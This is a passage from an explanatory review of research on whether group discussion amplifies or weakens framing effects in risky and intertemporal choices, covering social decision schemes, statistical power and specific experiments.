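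| Heart surgery | More cautious in both frames | None reported |
| Gamble for money | Generally more willing to take risks | None reported |

Later accounts conflict on the disease problem. Milch and colleagues report that groups showed a larger framing effect than individuals when they kept their members' frame, "at least for the gain frame", and a smaller one when they received the opposite frame. Stoner describes a shift towards caution in all the groups and mentions the weakening after a change of frame only for the company problem. In their review, Kerr and colleagues list "no effect" of discussion for Paese and colleagues in the summary table, but cite the same experiment in the text as evidence that groups are more susceptible to framing.

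These accounts may be describing the same data in different ways. Suppose individuals accept the risky option in four of nine choices in the gain frame and five in the loss frame, while groups accept it in three and four. Groups are more cautious than individuals in both frames, but the gap between the frames is one choice for each, so discussion has not changed the framing effect. Because the gain frame encourages caution, a reader who looks only at that frame will conclude that discussion amplified the effect.

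A researcher can measure framing bias by comparing choices in one frame with an even split, or by comparing choices between the two frames. Kerr and colleagues warn that the method can affect whether groups or individuals look more biased. The gap between the frames is the better measure here, because a general shift towards caution may matter a great deal to an organisation but doesn't mean that the wording has become more influential.

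If the framing effect did shrink in the groups that changed frames, both the current wording and the earlier preferences probably mattered. With the same invented figures for individuals and no general shift, groups that responded only to the current frame would accept four risky options in the gain frame and five in the loss frame. Groups that kept to their members' earlier answers would accept five in the gain frame and four in the loss frame, because the members now reading about gains had previously read about losses. A smaller effect in the usual direction falls between these two results.

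However, seeing both frames could weaken the effect even without discussion. Members of these groups had read both descriptions, and some may have noticed that the two were equivalent or tried to stay consistent with their first answer. When McKenzie and colleagues showed individuals both versions of the disease problem in turn, the framing effect was only 16 percentage points. So the opposite-frame result shows that a group's choice can depend on what its members read beforehand, but not that discussion helped them resist the new frame.

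### Attention to the issues and persuasive arguments

Neale and colleagues called their explanation "social accentuation". They argued that groups pay more attention than individuals to the issues that matter for a decision and disregard what doesn't, such as the wording of the options. If this is right, groups should show a smaller framing effect than individuals in most problems, and the reduction should come from what members say to each other.

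The 1986 result fits the first prediction, but the experiment did not test the second. Neale and colleagues measured what groups chose and recommended that later researchers also study how groups reach their choices. Without a record of the discussions, nobody can tell whether members noticed that the gain frame left out the 400 deaths or compromised for some other reason.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether discussion generally directs attention to what matters. Major cites research by Stasser and Titus, who found in 1985 that groups tend to discuss information their members already share and information that supports their initial preferences, which would strengthen an existing leaning. This objection isn't decisive for the disease problem, though, because all the members have the same page and none has information that the others lack and need.

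The theory of persuasive arguments could explain how groups amplify their members' initial preferences. When most members of a group prefer the sure option, more of them will have reasons to give for caution, and hearing those reasons may make everyone more cautious. Milch and colleagues cite work by Vinokur and Burnstein in the 1970s that linked the number and persuasiveness of arguments for risk or caution to members' initial preferences and to later shifts in the group's choice. If the gain frame produces a cautious majority and the loss frame a risk-taking one, the same process will widen the difference between the two sets of groups.

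But in some populations, as in the two Japanese samples, most people choose the sure option in either frame. Groups drawn from such a population would usually start with a cautious majority in both frames, so most arguments would favour caution. Discussion would then make all the groups more cautious without necessarily widening the gap between the two frames.

This could explain why the groups in Paese and colleagues' experiment became more cautious about heart surgery in both frames and generally bolder about gambling for money. People may have had more reasons for caution in a medical decision and more reasons for boldness with a gamble. The explanation is plausible, but it was fitted to the results after they were known. To test it, researchers would need to know which way each group leaned at the start and what its members said.

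The persuasive-arguments account also does not easily explain why McGuire and colleagues' computer groups, which discussed the same budgets, showed no framing effect. Typing may have reduced the number or force of their arguments, but that would need separate evidence. The results also don't support a general claim that groups resist framing, because the face-to-face groups did show the effect.

Major offers a simpler reason why some experiments find amplification and others attenuation. If individuals are already close to the cautious end of the scale, a group has little room to become more cautious and plenty of room to become bolder. A problem that strongly affects individuals therefore leaves less scope for amplification than one that affects them moderately. This is a good reason not to compare the three experiments without knowing where their individuals started. But a lack of room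 only limits how far groups can move outwards. It doesn't explain what brings them back towards the middle. (The next step is to work out what different decision rules do to the same initial preferences, which may reconcile some of the results without any special theory of discussion.)

### Few groups and many individuals

An experiment always has fewer groups than group members. If 240 people meet in groups of three, they make only 80 group decisions, or 40 for each of two frames. Kerr and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore detect a bias in individuals but miss one of the same size in groups.

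Suppose 240 people decide alone and another 240 decide in groups of three. Among both individuals and groups, 40% choose the risky option in the gain frame and 60% choose it in the loss frame, so the framing effect is 20 percentage points for both.

| | Decisions per frame | Framing effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 120 | 20 points | 8 to 32 points | 0.002 |
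| Groups | 40 | 20 points | −1 to 41 points | 0.07 |

The effect is the same size for groups as for individuals, but the estimate for groups is less precise. As a result, the effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for individuals but not for groups, and a careless researcher might report that group discussion eliminated it.

The imbalance can be much larger than in this example. In one jury experiment that Kerr and colleagues reviewed, the statistical tests had 255 error degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations) for individuals and 30 for groups. If groups vary as much as individuals do, an effect in that experiment would have to be almost three times as large in groups to be equally detectable.

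Researchers should test the difference between the two framing effects directly, but even then small experiments can settle very little. If the groups in the example had shown an effect of 10 points, half that of the individuals, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 35 points smaller in groups to about 15 points larger. The data would be compatible with a framing effect that is much weaker in groups, unchanged or moderately stronger.

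Small numbers of groups make attenuation look more common than it is, which matters most for Neale and colleagues' finding. Their result is somewhat stronger than a mere failure to find an effect in groups, because the groups reportedly moved towards the middle in both frames. Low statistical power can't explain the framing effect in McGuire and colleagues' face-to-face groups. But the lack of an effect in their computer groups doesn't establish that the medium made a difference, unless a direct comparison confirms it. Similarly, a non-significant difference between individuals and groups in Paese and colleagues' experiment wouldn't show that the two were equally susceptible to framing.

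For some other biases, studying only a few groups can have the opposite effect and make the groups look more biased than they are. For example, people often neglect useful background information, such as how common a disease is. Researchers detect this neglect by finding that the information doesn't change people's answers, and with few groups they can easily miss a real change.

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that directly compared individuals and groups on any of the 15 biases, and many of those reported neither a test of the difference nor the figures needed to calculate one. The studies also differed so much in their tasks and procedures that the reviewers decided against a meta-analysis. They listed five studies under framing but considered only these three informative about whether groups are more or less biased than individuals.

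A convincing answer would require far more people. An experiment with separate samples would need roughly 500 groups of three and 1,500 people deciding alone to have an 80% chance of detecting that groups halve the 28-point effect from the Many Labs project. The experiment could be smaller if the same people chose first alone and then together, because a group's choice is usually related to its members' earlier choices. But every member would then have answered the question before joining the group, as they did in all three of these experiments.

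## How individual preferences become a group choice

The early experiments found a larger framing effect in some groups and a smaller one in others. Either result could arise even if discussion never changed anyone's mind. In *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), the psychologist James Davis published a model for predicting a group's choice based on its members' preferences before they meet. The model's main component is a table, which Davis called a social decision scheme, that gives the probability of each group choice for every possible split of opinion. Kerr and colleagues used the model to work out when groups should be more biased than individuals, and concluded that there is no general answer.

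### From individual shares to group shares

Let p be the share of individuals who choose the risky option and r the number of members in each group. If people join groups at random, the probability that exactly k members of a group start out favouring the risky option is

π(k) = [r! / (k!(r − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(r − k)

The social decision scheme supplies d(k), the probability that a group with k such members ends up choosing the risky option. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every split gives P, the share of groups that choose it:

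P = π(0)d(0) + π(1)d(1) + … + π(r)d(r)

A researcher does this once for each frame. Individual bias, b, is the gap between the two individual shares, and group bias, B, is the gap between the two group shares. Relative bias is B − b.

In the 1981 experiment, 28% of students chose the risky option in the gain frame and 78% chose it in the loss frame. Suppose these students had met in groups of five. The table shows, in percentages, the probability of each starting split and the chance that the group chooses the risky option under three schemes.

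| Members favouring the risky option | Probability, gain frame | Probability, loss frame | Majority wins | Proportional | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 6.5 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 23.0 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 40.7 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 28.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under majority rule, a group takes the risk if at least three of its five members favour it at the start. About 14% of groups do so in the gain frame and 93% in the loss frame, so the framing effect grows from 50 points to 79. Under the proportional scheme, the group in effect follows one member picked at random, so the effect stays at 50 points. Under the equal-chance scheme, both options are equally likely to win if each has at least one supporter. The share of groups taking the risk is then 40% in the gain frame and 64% in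 the loss frame, so the effect shrinks to 24 points.

The majority scheme has by far the most evidence. According to Kerr and colleagues, it or a close variant describes how groups settle questions of attitude, choose between bets and reach jury verdicts. Researchers have found the equal-chance scheme in only a few unusual tasks and have never found a strictly proportional one, which they use mainly as a baseline.

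### When majority rule shrinks the effect

Majority rule doesn't always amplify framing effects. If 80% of individuals chose the risky option in the gain frame and 95% in the loss frame, groups of five would choose it about 94% and 99.9% of the time, so the effect would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 6. Groups would choose the risky option more often than individuals in both frames, but the loss-frame rate could rise by at most 5 points.

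The same calculation can be run on the samples described earlier.

| Sample | Individuals, gain and loss frame (%) | Framing effect | Groups of five under majority rule (%) | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28, 78 | 50 | 14, 93 | 79 |
| Many Labs average | 36, 64 | 28 | 25, 75 | 50 |
| Japanese interviewees | 31, 46 | 14 | 18, 42 | 24 |
| Imagined gamblers | 80, 95 | 15 | 94, 99.9 | 6 |

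In the Japanese row, groups would be more cautious than individuals in both frames, and the gap between the frames would be wider.

For groups of five, the dividing line can be worked out exactly. A small change in p changes P by 30p²(1 − p)² times as much. This multiplier is above 1 when p lies between about 24% and 76%, and it peaks at just under 1.9 when opinion is evenly divided. A small framing effect around an even split therefore nearly doubles, while one among people who mostly agree shrinks. Larger groups strengthen the pull, and the peak multiplier is 1.5 for three members and 2.7 for eleven. (This is one reason to be careful when comparing an experiment on groups of three with a board of eleven.)

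Kerr and colleagues make a related point about juries. Suppose information that jurors should ignore raises the conviction rate by 10 percentage points. If the evidence is balanced and the rate goes from 45% to 55%, majority rule enlarges the effect. If the case is weak and the rate goes from 5% to 15%, majority rule reduces it. Two researchers could study the same bias with the same methods and report opposite results because one used a weaker case.

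Most results for the disease problem fall in the range where majority rule amplifies the framing effect. So if Neale and colleagues' groups really did show a smaller effect than their individual members, majority voting is unlikely to be the reason, and something in the discussion must have reduced the effect.

### Group polarisation and the risky shift

The majority scheme can also explain group polarisation, a term the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced in 1969. If 60% of people prefer an option, more than 60% of randomly formed groups will contain a majority for it. Kerr and colleagues compare this to the 1992 American presidential election, in which Bill Clinton's lead of about 6 points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college, though no voter had to become more enthusiastic about him.

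Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, tested whether voting alone could produce risky and cautious shifts. Groups of five students at Harvard worked through lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Members chose first in private and then as a group, either by a public vote or after free discussion with no set rule. In 96% of 510 group decisions, the group picked the option most of its members had picked in private. When a group departed from its majority after a discussion, the shift was cautious eight times and risky six times.

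Yet whenever at least 60% of individuals preferred one of the lotteries, an even larger share of groups chose it. Comparing only the averages would have shown a cautious shift in some choices and a risky shift in others. Many of the older studies compared averages this way, so some of the shifts they reported may have involved no change of mind. Still, these lotteries are a weak test of persuasion, because nearly everyone agreed on many of them. The same groups also decided how generously to repay a gift, a decision with more possible answers. In that decision, discussion gave influence to a second member as well as the one in the middle. In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, a later version of the study, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak conclude that members close to the middle have some influence in both kinds of decision.

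### One member who sees the answer

For some problems, one member with the right answer can be enough for the group to get it right. Someone who solves an arithmetic problem can show the others why the answer is correct, no matter how many of them had it wrong. Psychologists call this scheme "truth wins".

Suppose each person has a 20% chance of noticing that the gain frame and the loss frame describe the same programmes. The chance that nobody in a group of five notices is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so 67% of groups have at least one member who does. If that member persuades the others and the group then makes the same choice under either frame, the framing effect across all groups can't exceed 33 points, because only the remaining 33% of groups can respond to the frame. Individual students in the 1981 experiment showed an effect of 50 points, so deciding in these groups would attenuate it.

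With the smaller effects of recent studies, an experimenter would need to know fairly precisely how many people notice to predict whether groups will show a larger or smaller framing effect than individuals. For example, suppose the individual shares are 36% and 64%, as in Many Labs. Suppose also that people who notice are evenly split between the options in either frame, that the groups they persuade are too, and that groups in which nobody notices vote by majority. If 20% of people notice, the effect falls from 28 points among individuals to about 20 among groups. If 10% notice, it rises to about 32.

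One member noticing the correct answer may not be enough, because groups sometimes adopt it only when at least two members support it. If each member independently has a 20% chance of noticing it, only about 26% of groups of five would have at least two who do.

Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986 when a group should be able to recognise a right answer, and Kerr and colleagues list their four conditions:

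- The members share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to find the answer.
- Members who haven't found it can recognise it when someone presents it.
- Those who have found it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

The disease problem meets these conditions only in part, so "truth wins" is an optimistic assumption about framing. Simple subtraction proves that the two descriptions match, but it doesn't show which programme is better. A group also usually sees only one description, so a member has to think of the other unprompted and then convince colleagues that it should matter. Frisch's experiments showed that many people don't believe it should. Among individuals, spelling out the missing outcomes removes only about half the effect.

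Groups can also find a wrong answer convincing. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. When two members of a four-person group had avoided the error in private and two had made it, the group made it 69% of the time. Even groups whose four members had all been right made it 37% of the time. The wrong answer evidently had better, or at least more appealing, arguments behind it. If a sure gain or a chance to avoid a loss has the same sort of appeal, discussion could strengthen a framing effect more than voting would.

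### What the model leaves out

A social decision scheme describes which groups made which choice, but not how they reached it. The majority scheme would fit equally well if members took a vote, if dissenters gave in to avoid conflict, or if the majority had better arguments. It also considers only how many members prefer each option, so a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

Companies are also likely to violate the assumption of random membership, because people who work together may have been hired for similar reasons and trained in the same way. In the extreme case, where the members of each group always agree, the group chooses what any one member would have chosen, so majority rule does not amplify individual preferences.

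The simplest use of the model also assumes that the same scheme applies in both frames, so that the frame may change what members prefer beforehand but not how easily each side wins the argument. McGuire and colleagues' budgeting experiment casts some doubt on this. Kerr and colleagues reproduce the decisions of its three-person groups, sorted by how the members had first split. Divided groups that met face to face chose the sure option in 10 of 13 decisions in the gain frame and the risky option in 8 of 10 in the loss frame. A lone supporter of the sure option prevailed over two opponents in five of six decisions in the gain frame, and a lone supporter of the risky option did so in six of eight in the loss frame.

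Majority rule can't produce that pattern. McGuire and colleagues suggested that once someone had argued for taking a sure gain, or for gambling to avoid a sure loss, the argument seemed self-evidently correct to people. The computer groups showed no such pattern. But the numbers are tiny, and the difference between the frames was not statistically significant.

Better estimates would require many participants because some splits are rare. With the 1981 shares, only about one in 2,000 five-person groups would start the loss frame with no one favouring the risky option. For two versions of a case put to 12-person juries, Kerr and colleagues calculate that getting ten juries for every possible split would require 3,120 people, even if all splits were equally common.

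### Separating the vote from the discussion

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, measured the two influences separately. They put 156 students in Rotterdam into sessions of three. Everyone first made a set of choices alone. In the second stage, 39 groups talked freely, then 21 of them decided by majority and 18 by unanimous agreement. Students in the 13 control sessions kept deciding alone. In the third stage, everyone decided alone.

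The first-stage answers show how each trio would have voted without discussion. If the real groups' choices differed from these simulated votes by more than practice would explain, discussion had an effect. If members kept the new answers in the third stage, the discussion had probably changed their minds and not just their votes.

All the gambles offered gains, so the experiment did not test gain and loss frames. But one of the tasks resembles a framing problem, because its layout hides that one option is better. A 20-sided die determined the payment. Gamble A paid €35 on four faces, €30 on one, €5 on three and nothing on twelve. Gamble B paid €35 on five faces, €10 on two, €5 on one and nothing on twelve. If each gamble's 20 payments are ranked from highest to lowest, B's are always at least as large as A's. But someone who compares only the amounts, €35, €30 and €5 against €35, €10 and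 €5, may well choose A. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the better gamble in tasks of this kind.

| Treatment | Alone, first stage | Simulated majority vote, first stage | Second stage | Alone, third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.6 | 33.8 | 48.7 (alone) | 55.9 |
| Majority | 42.9 | 41.9 | 63.8 (group) | 62.2 |
| Unanimity | 31.5 | 22.2 | 48.9 (group) | 50.4 |

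Most people got these problems wrong at first, so voting alone would have made groups slightly worse than individuals, as the model predicts. The real groups did much better than the simulated ones. Part of this advantage came from practice, since performance in the control sessions improved too. The rest came from the nearly 40% of groups in which someone pointed out that one gamble was better than the other. Groups where nobody made this argument did no better than the controls.

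Baillon and colleagues credit the improvement to both voting and discussion, but their simulated votes suggest that voting could have helped only after discussion had persuaded more members. Groups were not randomly assigned to hear the argument, and in the majority treatment the members of groups that heard it had already done better in the first stage, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of discussion somewhat. Even so, the improvement lasted when members went back to deciding alone, as "truth wins" would predict when an answer is easy to demonstrate.

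The other tasks had no such answer. They were versions of the Allais paradox, like the pair of problems that Tversky and Kahneman gave to money managers. In one version, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, then choose again with all the chances of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, they should make the same choice both times, but many switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one. In the unanimity treatment, 45% of individual pairs of choices followed this pattern in the first stage, compared with 63% in the simulated majority votes and 59% in the real groups. The rate fell to 50% when members decided alone again. The groups violated the theory more often than individuals did, and combining members' individual choices by majority vote accounts for nearly all of the difference.

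As in the earlier example of a five-person committee, a group can switch even when most of its members are consistent. In a group of three, if one member always takes the safer gamble and another always takes the riskier one, their votes cancel out and the third member decides both votes. If 30% of a population is always safe, 30% is always risky and 40% switches in this way, about 57% of randomly formed trios will switch. A committee that votes on related papers at successive meetings can have the same problem, and persuading most of its members to be consistent may not solve it.

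### Why people change their votes in a group

The simulated votes assume that people vote in a group as they would choose alone. According to the diffusion of responsibility theory, an early 1960s explanation of the risky shift, people vote for more risk in a group than they would choose alone because they feel less to blame for a bad outcome when the decision is shared. The theory can't explain why some groups shift towards caution.

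In 2006 the economists Eliaz, Ray and Razin proposed an explanation for why people may choose differently in a group than on their own. A member's vote affects the outcome only if it is decisive, so voting for a gamble means choosing some chance of the gamble and some chance of whatever the group does otherwise. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes may judge that mixture differently from the gamble alone.

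Jagau and Offerman (2018) work through examples like this one in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*. Suppose someone values money at face value but, when weighing a gamble, squares the probability of getting at least each amount. A 60% chance of €20 is then worth 0.36 × 20 = 7.2, so the person prefers it to a sure €5. In a group, suppose their vote has a 40% chance of being decisive and the group will otherwise take the €5. Voting for the gamble gives a 24% chance of €20, a 60% chance of €5 and a 16% chance of nothing, which this person values at about 4.4. Voting for the sure €5 is worth 5, so someone who would gamble alone votes for safety in the group. If the group's default were the gamble, any shift would be towards risk.

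The rival explanation is conformity: people move towards what most of the others want. To compare the two explanations, Jagau and Offerman put 280 people in Amsterdam into groups of five. The members chatted online for three minutes to get acquainted but never discussed the gambles. They first made choices alone, such as between a sure €8 and a 60% chance of €16, and then faced the same choices in one of several group settings.

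Participants changed their choice in 24% of the cases where they could. They moved towards risk in 21% of possible cases and towards caution in 28%, but the difference was not significant. In the setting designed to favour Eliaz and colleagues' theory, a default applied 60% of the time whatever the participant chose. Participants moved towards the default in 27% of cases and away from it in 24%, and this difference was not significant either.

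Learning what most of their group had chosen had a much larger effect on participants. When there was no default, those in the minority switched 42% of the time and those in the majority 14%. When a member's choice could also decide what the others were paid, they switched 53% and 15% of the time.

Some of that gap would probably have appeared without any conformity. People in the minority are more likely to have answered carelessly the first time, and would often change their answer on a second attempt anyway. Jagau and Offerman did not run a version in which people simply chose twice, so the size of this effect is unknown. But across all the settings that revealed the majority's choice, the gap between minority and majority members was about twice as large when other people's money was at stake (35 points against 17), which carelessness doesn't explain. People seem to conform partly out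 of consideration for their colleagues, or concern about what their colleagues would think.

This kind of conformity need not change the outcome of a majority vote, because dissenters join the side that was already going to win. It matters more when a decision has to be unanimous, or when one person decides for everyone after hearing what the others think. It also makes meeting minutes a poor guide to members' private preferences, because a group that voted unanimously may have started out split three to two.

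## Existing work teams and what they said in discussion

In the three early experiments, every member answered the question alone before the group met, so it was hard to tell how much of a group's choice came from the meeting and how much from the opinions people brought to it. Milch and colleagues compared groups whose members had first answered alone with groups whose members had not. They also recruited people who already knew each other and recorded what they said.

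The 102 participants formed 34 groups of three. About 62% of the groups came from student clubs, and the rest worked together in university laboratories or offices. These were real teams, but their members' median age was 22, so they were unlike most boards of directors. Each group made two decisions by consensus, one about a disease and one about money. Members had considered one of the two privately beforehand and saw the other for the first time in the meeting. The frame was the same on both occasions.

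The first decision was a version of the disease problem set in New York. West Nile virus was expected to infect 600 Columbia University students, and the group had to choose between two vaccine research programmes. The numbers and odds were the same as in the original problem, but the outcomes were students protected or infected instead of lives saved or lost.

| | Decisions | Chose risky option, gain frame (%) | Chose risky option, loss frame (%) | Framing effect (points) |
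|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 54 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Prepared groups | 18 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Unprepared groups | 16 | 60 | 83 | 23 |

The prepared groups chose the risky option exactly as often as their members had alone. Under majority voting, about 90% of the groups that read the loss frame would have chosen it, but only ten prepared groups read that frame, so the difference from the actual result is one group.

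Milch and colleagues summarise the framing effect with Cramér's φ (phi), which measures how closely two variables are related on a scale from 0 to 1. They report 0.40 for individuals and 0.27 for all the groups together. By the convention they use, the first is a medium effect and the second a small one, which makes groups look less susceptible to framing. But the 0.40 seems to be a mistake. *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research* (Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues, 2012) reports that 12 of 24 individuals chose the risky option in the gain frame and 24 of 30 in the loss frame, which gives a φ of about 0.32. The cutoff between small and medium is 0.30, so the two labels describe nearly equal effects.

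Even with the published figures, the study does not show that framing affects groups less than individuals, because neither the prepared nor the unprepared groups differed significantly from individuals in the size of the effect. For the unprepared groups, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from an effect 56 points smaller than that of individuals to one 42 points larger.

### Written reasons and transcripts

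Participants wrote down their reasons after each decision, and coders sorted these reasons and the transcribed discussions by content. People deciding alone used the language of their frame. On average, they mentioned illness or death more often in the loss frame (0.80 times, compared with 0.25 in the gain frame) and helping or saving people more often in the gain frame (1.13 times, compared with 0.57 in the loss frame).

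When the same people wrote reasons as a group, the difference in references to saving disappeared, with averages of 0.60 in the loss frame and 0.63 in the gain frame. Milch and colleagues take this as evidence that framing had less influence on how groups reasoned. However, the gap closed because groups in the gain frame wrote less about saving, while those in the loss frame wrote about it as often as before. Groups also gave fewer reasons in total, which may explain some of the drop. Their references to illness and death still differed by frame.

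Reasons to do with certainty were the best guide to what a group chose. The table below counts the groups that made each choice.

| Written references to certainty | Gain frame: sure option | Gain frame: risky option | Loss frame: sure option | Loss frame: risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| One or two | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Twenty of the 22 groups that did not mention certainty took the risk, while nine of the 12 that mentioned it chose the sure option. In a statistical model, references to certainty strongly predicted the groups' choices, but the frame on its own was not a significant predictor.

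Milch and colleagues argue that this supports Kahneman and Tversky's certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. But the certainty effect should make a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss less attractive. Groups in the loss frame that mentioned certainty should therefore have been more likely to gamble, yet three of the four chose the sure loss. Four groups are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits a general liking for certainty better than it fits prospect theory. The coding may also have made the link look stronger than it was, since one remark counted as a reference to certainty, "I'd rather be 100% certain", nearly restates the choice.

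The researchers also tested for mediation, meaning whether the frame changed people's choices by changing how much they thought about certainty. They could test this only in individuals, because the frame had no significant effect on the groups' choices, and they did not find it. The frame only weakly predicted whether people mentioned certainty, and controlling for those mentions reduced the frame's estimated effect only slightly, from −1.39 to −1.24 on the model's scale. When the model also included mentions of illness or death and of avoiding a sure loss, the frame's effect was close to zero. But these were the best predictors among about 20 coded categories in a sample of 54 people, so that result needs repeating.

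Milch and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of written reasons, which is that people may invent them afterwards to justify a choice. The transcripts are better evidence because the discussion came before the decision. Groups that voiced more support for the sure option were more likely to choose it, while those that made more analytic arguments, or talked more about the greater good, were more likely to take the risk. The researchers infer that the arguments drove the decisions. They may be right, but a group in which two members already prefer the sure option will also produce more arguments for it, even if nobody changes their mind. Separating these explanations would require comparing groups that started with the same split of opinion, and the analysis did not include members' starting preferences.

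The coding scheme also had no category for restating the options in the other frame, so the coded transcripts don't show how often someone in a gain-frame group pointed out that 400 students would fall ill, or whether doing so made any difference.

### Money now or in three months

The second decision was about when to receive a cash prize that the three members would share. In the delay frame, the group could have $65 that day or wait three months for a larger sum, which rose in steps from $70 to $120. In the accelerate frame, it could have $75 in three months or a smaller sum that day, from $20 to $70. The researchers had picked two groups at random to receive what they chose.

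The switching point gives a discount factor, the value today of $1 received in a year. More patient groups have higher factors. If a group is indifferent between $65 now and $75 in three months, its factor is (65/75)^4, or about 0.56. The exponent is 4 because a year has four three-month periods.

Individuals are usually less patient when asked to delay a reward than when offered the chance to bring it forward. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues found discount factors of 0.34 for delaying a gift certificate and 0.57 for accelerating it. The standard explanation is loss aversion, which can matter here, unlike in the disease problem. Someone who expects the money today treats waiting as a loss, and the larger sum has to make up for it.

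| | Delay frame | Accelerate frame |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (54) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Prepared groups (18) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Unprepared groups (15) | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Individuals and prepared groups differed in the usual direction, but neither difference was significant. Unprepared groups showed the opposite pattern, and those in the delay frame were willing to wait for almost no extra money. These groups also talked the longest, averaging about seven minutes compared with two and a half to three and a half in the other groups, and mentioned their group's needs most often. Milch and colleagues suggest that encountering the question together made members more aware of the support they could give each other.

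This striking result rests on only 15 groups, seven or eight per frame. The average and standard error reported for the delay frame would fit six groups that waited for every sum on the list and one that held out for about $75. The researchers had not predicted a reversal either; they expected the frame to matter less to unprepared groups, but it mattered more.

The statistics are also weaker than they first appear. The degrees of freedom in the comparison with individuals imply that the analysis counted each group's answer three times, once per member. The comparison between prepared and unprepared groups counted each answer once, and its p-value was only just below 0.05. (The sample sizes don't quite add up: 54 people are listed as answering each question alone, which makes 108, but only 102 took part and each answered one.)

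The researchers considered whether unusually patient groups had ended up in the delay frame by chance. They thought this unlikely because the same groups had not taken longer over the disease problem. That is evidence that the groups were not unusually talkative, but it is weak evidence about how patient they were.

Weber and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They found that people asked to delay a reward tend to think first of reasons to take it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. A discussion might change that order if someone opens with the case for waiting. But when Weber and colleagues made individuals list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference between the frames disappeared (0.41 and 0.48) but did not reverse.

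Later and larger studies give more support to the idea that groups are patient than to the reversal. Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021), in *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups*, found that groups of three were more patient than individuals, and traced this to groups where at least one member had a lot to gain from waiting. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group collaboration reduces delay discounting of intertemporal choices and its duration*, found the same in 71 pairs of Chinese students. In their second experiment, 36 groups of three discussed their choices, while the members of 31 other groups chose on their group's behalf without talking. Both sets became more patient by similar amounts, so thinking about the group may matter more than discussion. The change had faded a week later. Neither team compared delaying with accelerating, and the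 reversal is best treated as tentative until someone does so with far more groups.

### The same choice by conference call

Handgraaf and colleagues repeated the West Nile problem with 33 new groups of three strangers, who spoke by conference call while looking at a shared web page. Participants were 35 years old on average. About half the groups had answered privately first, no more than half an hour before the call. The researchers compared the new groups with the face-to-face groups from 2009, so participants were not randomly assigned to a way of meeting. They excluded three of the 67 groups, two for extreme completion times and one because of a recording error.

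| | Chose risky option, gain frame | Chose risky option, loss frame | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, 2009 | 12 of 24 | 24 of 30 | 30 |
| Individuals, online | 11 of 24 | 22 of 27 | 36 |
| Groups, face to face | 10 of 18 | 12 of 15 | 24 |
| Groups, online | 9 of 16 | 13 of 15 | 30 |
| All prepared groups | 8 of 16 | 15 of 17 | 38 |
| All unprepared groups | 11 of 18 | 10 of 13 | 16 |

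(The published table has its online and face-to-face headings the wrong way round, as the percentages in the text make clear. The counts here are under the right ones.)

Across all 64 groups, 56% took the risk in the gain frame and 83% in the loss frame. This 27-point difference was statistically significant, although the difference among the face-to-face groups alone was not. The earlier result is therefore not evidence that groups are immune to framing. The effect among all the individuals was 33 points, so groups and individuals still look much alike.

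Online groups were no less susceptible to framing than groups that met in person. McGuire and colleagues' computer groups had shown no framing effect in 1987, but they typed their messages, whereas these online groups could hear each other. The online groups also voiced about 154 separate thoughts on average in three and a half minutes, compared with 93 in just under five minutes for the face-to-face groups.

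Estimating the difference between the online and face-to-face framing effects as precisely as the overall effect would take about four times as many groups. Handgraaf and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that their sample was large enough to detect an influence of the medium on the framing effect because it was large enough to detect the framing effect itself. The online effect could plausibly have been some 35 points smaller than the face-to-face one, or nearly 50 points larger.

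The same caution applies to preparation. Handgraaf and colleagues found that preparation made no significant difference, but in the last two rows of the table the framing effect is 22 points larger in prepared groups, the direction Milch and colleagues had originally predicted. The data are compatible with anything from a 66-point gap in that direction to a 21-point gap in the other.

### Whether members should form a view before they meet

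Milch and colleagues conclude that preparing for meetings "may in fact be counterproductive for some decisions". Their evidence comes mainly from the money task and is mixed even there, since unprepared groups were very patient in the delay frame but slightly less patient than individuals in the accelerate frame. A committee that skipped preparation because of this experiment would depend on the wording of its papers for the better result.

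Research on other kinds of decision gives better grounds for concern, including a finding that prepared groups were less willing to abandon failing projects. In an experiment by Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010, *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*), students formed a preference among three job candidates from incomplete information, then read a record of a discussion that contained all the information. People in this position tend to judge new information more favourably when it supports the candidate they already prefer. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that this alone would lead almost half of groups to miss the best candidate, even if members shared everything they knew.

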